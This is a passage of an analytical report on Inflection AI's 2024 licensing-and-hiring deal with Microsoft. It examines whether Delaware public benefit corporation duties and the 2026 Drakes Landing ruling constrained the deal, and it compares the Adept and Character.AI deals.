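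On 26 August Inflection announced a limit on free use of Pi. White told Axios that the limit was aimed at people who sent many messages a minute for hours at a time, and that it would reduce the company's use of processors without affecting too many users. Users could also now export their conversations, to keep or to use with another chatbot. Inflection was working with the Data Transfer Initiative, which develops ways to move personal data between services, on a method that other companies could adopt.

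Until shortly before then, the company had considered phasing out the consumer version of Pi entirely. Microsoft told the CMA that the August announcement was further evidence that Inflection still controlled its chatbot.

In Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025), White insisted that Inflection was independent. He said Microsoft had copied Inflection's code under the licence but had received no user information. Inflection had since bought two small companies, BoostKPI and Jelled.ai, to help its systems work with data, email and accounts. Hundreds of customers were paying to build on its models, and a wealth management firm was using them on its own network so that its data never left. Inflection was still making new models but had given up competing with companies planning systems of 500,000 or a million processors.

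White also told Tech Brew that he saw keeping Pi going as part of the company's role as a public benefit corporation. He said the board supported this, even if it looked like giving the product away. He gave business reasons too, saying that Pi showed customers what the technology could do and that Inflection learned from how people used it. Inflection had recently considered withdrawing Pi, so White's explanation is weak evidence that the company's legal form required it to keep the service.

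The company's public descriptions of itself changed with its strategy. In a February 2025 press release, Inflection AI said that White had "refounded" it in March 2024 with a mission concerning "enterprise intelligence". The release's standard description of the company did not mention a public benefit. In July 2026 Inflection AI (2026) again described itself as a public benefit corporation and announced a return to consumer products. It launched Pi Journeys, an experimental service that helps people through changes such as becoming a parent or a caregiver, and gave Pi better memory and tools for reminders and shopping. The company now coordinates several models instead of relying on a single proprietary one, according to a summary of VentureBeat's *Inflection AI returns to consumer market with Pi Journeys after Microsoft upheaval*.

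The company appears to be the same legal entity that made the deal. Inflection AI's *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated in June, names Inflection AI, Inc. as the operator of its services. White was still chief executive in July 2026, and Hoffman endorsed the new products as a co-founder. No sale of the company has come to light, but its current shareholders and the number of original investors who still hold stock are not publicly known.

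## Whether public benefit status constrained the deal

Nothing public shows that Inflection's PBC status changed any term of its deal with Microsoft. Some of the possible constraints applied only to a type of transaction the companies did not use. Only stockholders could enforce the others, and Inflection had reportedly promised its investors a profit.

| Possible constraint | Did it apply? | Who could invoke it? | Any sign of use? |
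|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on a merger | No | Stockholders | None |
| Vote on selling substantially all assets | Probably not | Stockholders | None |
| Vote to drop PBC status | No | Stockholders | None |
| Balancing duty | Yes | Holders of at least 2% of the shares | None at the time of the deal |
| Disinterestedness condition of the safe harbour | Yes, for any director relying on the safe harbour | The same holders, in court | Unknown whether any director abstained |
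| Balancing suit | Available | The same holders | No suit found |
| Benefit statement | Yes, every two years | Stockholders | None published |

### The votes that the deal avoided

Delaware requires a stockholder vote before any corporation, PBC or not, merges or sells substantially all its assets. Microsoft bought no shares and Inflection did not merge with anyone, so the merger requirement did not apply.

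The second rule is less clear-cut. Delaware courts ask whether the assets sold are vital to the business and whether the sale substantially affects the company's existence and purpose. A stockholder could have argued that an AI company without its researchers has sold everything that matters. The CMA's view that the team was the core of the business would have supported that argument.

A Delaware court would probably not have treated the deal as a sale of substantially all of Inflection's assets. Employees are not property that a company can sell, and Inflection's staff resigned individually. The non-exclusive licence left Inflection owning its technology. The CMA looked at the substance of the transaction rather than its legal form, but Delaware courts usually respect the form that the parties choose, even if another route to a similar result would have needed a vote.

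The waiver gave investors some leverage because of the risk of a lawsuit, but investors in an ordinary corporation could have used that risk in the same way. Any vetoes Inflection's investors had negotiated are not public.

Inflection remained a PBC, so the deal did not involve dropping that status. The 2020 amendments had already lowered the vote needed to drop it. According to the law firm Cooley, they also removed the associated appraisal rights, which let dissenting stockholders demand payment for their shares at a value set by a court. Even the older, stricter rules would not have covered the deal, because it consisted of a licence and job offers.

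### The duties that did apply

The balancing duty covers everything the directors do in managing the company, including granting a licence and giving up legal claims. It does not bind employees. California, where Inflection is based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so the board could not have made its staff stay.

OpenAI's board had faced the same problem four months earlier, although a nonprofit then controlled that company. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts how nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned within days.

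Inflection's directors could still have refused the waiver and the licence that Microsoft wanted, and the law required them to consider Pi's users when deciding. *Insights from Experience*, published a year earlier by the lawyers Sreepada and Zatylny, recommended that the minutes of each board meeting record how a PBC's directors applied the balancing test to a proposed deal. For deals paid for in the buyer's shares, it suggested asking whether the buyer would be a suitable steward of the public benefit. The minutes of Inflection's meeting of 13 March 2024, which are not public, might show whether its directors asked anything similar.

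A year later, White gave the company's public benefit status as one reason for keeping Pi, which is the clearest statement that the status influenced a decision. White also told Tech Brew that being a PBC "gives people a way to at least ask us" why they should trust the company not to abandon them. Pi's users have no right to enforce the answer.

The disinterestedness condition was the most likely to cause the directors trouble. Hoffman was a director of both companies, so he could have lost the safe harbour by voting for the deal. So could Suleyman, if he was a director, because he was about to take a senior job at Microsoft. A court would then have reviewed the decision under Delaware's ordinary rules, which are strict when conflicted directors control the outcome. Losing the safe harbour would not automatically have made either man liable.

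Stockholders could have learned from a benefit statement how the board justified the deal, though the statement could not have stopped it. If Inflection was a PBC from its founding, its second statement was due around March 2026 and should have covered the period of the deal. Sreepada and Zatylny advise buyers to read a PBC's statements before a transaction. Microsoft, already an investor, was entitled to any statements Inflection had issued to its stockholders.

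### What the waiver left open

The CMA's description of the waiver does not mention claims against Inflection's own directors. Based on that wording, a stockholder who signed could still have sued the directors for approving the deal without properly weighing the public benefit. But the CMA removed another commitment by Inflection from the same paragraph, and investors who sold their shares back may have signed separate releases.

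The reported buyback would also have changed who could sue. Investors who sold all their shares could not bring a balancing suit, because plaintiffs must hold shares on the day they file. If Inflection cancelled the shares it bought, the remaining holders' percentages would have risen, making it easier for them to reach the 2% threshold.

No lawsuit or public objection by an Inflection stockholder has come to light. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that there was no Delaware case law on PBCs before July 2026. That rules out an earlier published judgment on Inflection, but not a private complaint, a settlement or a request to inspect the company's records. Delaware generally allows three years to sue for breach of directors' duties, so the usual deadline for a suit over this deal is March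 2027.

### The *Drakes Landing* ruling

In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed a suit by investors in MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower's own loans required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it needed money urgently. Two of its lenders, the funds Tilden Park and King Street, held about $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its common stock. They offered $20 million, later raised to $28.1 million, on condition that they could convert their debt into shares at a low price.

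That price was eventually $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's last funding round, in 2021. Conversion would give the two funds nearly 85% of the company.

MPower's board gave the decision to a committee of three directors who had no stake in the outcome. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and invited competing offers. Stockholders with more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote. MPower never held one, and the committee approved the financing on 28 March 2025. Investors holding nearly 30% of the common stock then sued the committee's members for breach of duty and the two funds for helping them.

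The investors relied on the Revlon duty, which requires directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware corporation to seek the best price reasonably available. Courts also review those directors' conduct more closely than usual. Cook separated the duty from the closer review. The duty cannot govern the conduct of PBC directors, because it conflicts with their balancing duty.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrated the difference to Ortutay with Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run the platform, but his offer was so high that their duties required them to accept it. Directors of a PBC could have taken such doubts into account.

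The safe harbour settled the case, so Cook left open whether the closer review might survive in a modified form, which he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny. A court applying it would ask whether the directors had balanced the three interests within a range of reasonableness.

The investors conceded that the committee was disinterested. They argued that it had not searched thoroughly enough for a better offer, but this argument concerned only their own financial interests. Their complaint did not allege that the committee had failed to inform itself about the other interests it had to balance. They raised that point only in a later brief, without supporting facts. They also had not used their right to request MPower's records before suing.

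The safe harbour's last condition excludes decisions that no sensible person would approve, but it did not help them either. Cook equated such a decision with waste, in which a company gets essentially nothing for what it gives, whereas MPower had received the cash it needed.

The ruling leaves unclear whether ignoring one of the three interests is enough for directors to lose the safe harbour, and a later court may have to decide. Cooley reads the ruling as requiring a plaintiff to show that directors failed to inform themselves about all three. Taken literally, that would protect directors who studied only the price, and would leave little of the balancing duty. But Cooley also warns that a board whose records cover only the price would be exposed.

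### How the ruling would apply to Inflection

Inflection's directors acted two years before this ruling, but a court considering their decision now would interpret the same sections of the statute. It might first ask whether Microsoft had acquired control of Inflection. MPower's lenders stood to own most of the company and gained the right to appoint seven directors and to veto mergers, new debt and management appointments. Microsoft took no shares in the deal, and Inflection kept control of its remaining business.

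The Revlon duty would therefore probably not have applied even if Inflection had been an ordinary corporation. If so, its directors gained little from the freedom that *Drakes Landing* confirmed.

A claim of waste would almost certainly have failed, because Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million. Whether the directors were informed depends on what they read and discussed about users. A stockholder could try to find this out by requesting the board's papers.

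Hoffman's and Suleyman's independence would have been easier to challenge than that of MPower's committee. Tilden Park had chosen two of MPower's directors, who abstained from the board's initial vote on the proposed terms. Cook observed that being chosen by one party to a deal does not by itself make a director conflicted, and that the investors had not alleged that either director held a position or financial interest in the fund. Hoffman, by contrast, was a Microsoft director and owed duties to its stockholders. A committee without Hoffman or Suleyman could have avoided the problem, but it is unknown whether Inflection formed one.

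Hoffman's conflict of interest might also have affected directors who had none. The statute limits damages for a failure to balance "in the absence of a conflict of interest". Cook noted that this phrase could refer to the whole board or only to the directors who made the decision, but did not choose between them. If it refers to the whole board, Hoffman's position could have weakened his colleagues' protection even if he had abstained.

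The safe harbour could have mattered to Microsoft too. Cook wrote that if it protects the directors, a claim that the other party helped them breach their duties also fails. A charter clause that only spares directors from paying damages does not defeat such a claim. Microsoft therefore had its own reason to want Inflection's directors to follow a sound process.

Delaware's 2025 amendment to its rules on conflicts would be a further obstacle for a stockholder suing today. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, explain that the amended rules protect most transactions that disinterested directors approve in good faith and without gross negligence. The amendment generally covers earlier deals that nobody had challenged by then.

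An investor who had made a profit would have had trouble proving a financial loss, and a court could hardly have ordered the staff to return to Inflection. A suit brought for the sake of Pi's users could have established that the directors were wrong without restoring what the users had lost.

### Whether the deal served the stated benefit

The case against the deal is that investors and staff gained from it while Pi's users lost the team that built their chatbot. The evidence supports most of this. Microsoft told the CMA that the former Inflection employees worked only on its own AI projects, centred on Copilot. Inflection turned to business customers and considered withdrawing the consumer version of Pi. Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Probe Into Microsoft’s Inflection AI Staff Hiring* described the remaining company as much smaller, with a less ambitious business model. The investors' gains are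 less certain because the reports describe promised returns.

Inflection still runs Pi, so users did not lose the product itself. The stated benefit did not require a particular team to keep developing Pi, and it also covers software for businesses. Because this purpose is so broad, it is hard to show whether the directors pursued or betrayed it.

The case for the deal is that it kept Inflection alive, left it with its technology and gave the departing team more money to work on consumer AI. It is well documented that Inflection kept its technology. It is plausible that the team had more money for consumer AI, since Microsoft had far greater resources and the CMA found that the team continued its consumer work there. But Inflection's charter does not bind Microsoft. Inflection's directors could reasonably have considered the possible public benefit of better consumer AI from Microsoft, but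 they had no say over what Copilot became.

The claim that the deal saved the company is the weakest. Inflection had announced $1.3 billion in new funding only nine months earlier, and no public document shows that it was about to run out of money. The CMA received no submission or evidence that it should compare the deal with anything other than the conditions before it. If Inflection had been close to failure, Microsoft could have argued that the deal therefore did little harm to competition. Microsoft may not have needed that argument, though, because Inflection was already such a weak competitor.

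The CMA found "compelling evidence" that Inflection would have struggled to achieve its ambitions, which supports the view that it needed a new plan, though not necessarily this one. The directors might have kept a smaller consumer team, found another partner or sold the whole company to a buyer willing to maintain Pi. It is not known which of these they considered, or whether the staff would have stayed for any of them. The evidence does not show that the directors breached their duty, or that concern for the public led them to choose this deal.

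### Adept and Character.AI

Two other AI startups made similar deals in the summer of 2024. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, with other co-founders and part of the team, and took a non-exclusive licence to some of Adept's technology. Google rehired Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, with some of their researchers, and also took a non-exclusive licence. Most of Character.AI's staff stayed, but Inflection lost almost everyone.

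Neither company is known to have been a PBC, although only their charters would show this for certain. If both were ordinary corporations, Inflection's PBC status did not lead to a visibly different kind of deal. Buyers had the same reasons to avoid a full acquisition in all three cases, including speed and the risk of a long merger review.

White told Tech Brew that being a PBC lets Inflection make choices that are better for society, and cited "some really bad incidents" at Character.AI as an example of what harms both people and the industry. But the two companies also differed in products, users and management, so comparing them does not show what effect PBC status had.

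Three deals are too few to measure the effect of PBC status, particularly with only one known PBC among them. The sample also excludes any deal that a PBC's directors refused. A board that turned down an offer in order to protect its users would probably never announce it, so the public cases may make PBC status look like a weaker constraint than it is.

### Research on PBC status at AI companies

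Recent research has concentrated on larger companies than Inflection. Lévesque compares Google, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that all three ultimately resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests. That is consistent with PBC status having a weak effect, but the comparison does not include Inflection.

Fan and Nguyen, whose case studies are OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose legally requiring AI startups to have a board safety committee. Such a committee might have questioned how Inflection would maintain Pi safely after losing its engineers, but it would not have given users a vote or a right to sue.

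Public officials had much more influence over OpenAI's conversion into a PBC than over Inflection's deal. The conversion is a case study in NYU School of Law's *Grunin Tepper Report* (2026), a survey of benefit corporations and similar legal forms. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to oppose the restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). One requires the new company's directors to put the charitable mission ahead of stockholders' interests in decisions about safety and security. The attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI, unlike Inflection, began as a charity. Inflection's directors only had to balance the public's interests against those of its investors.
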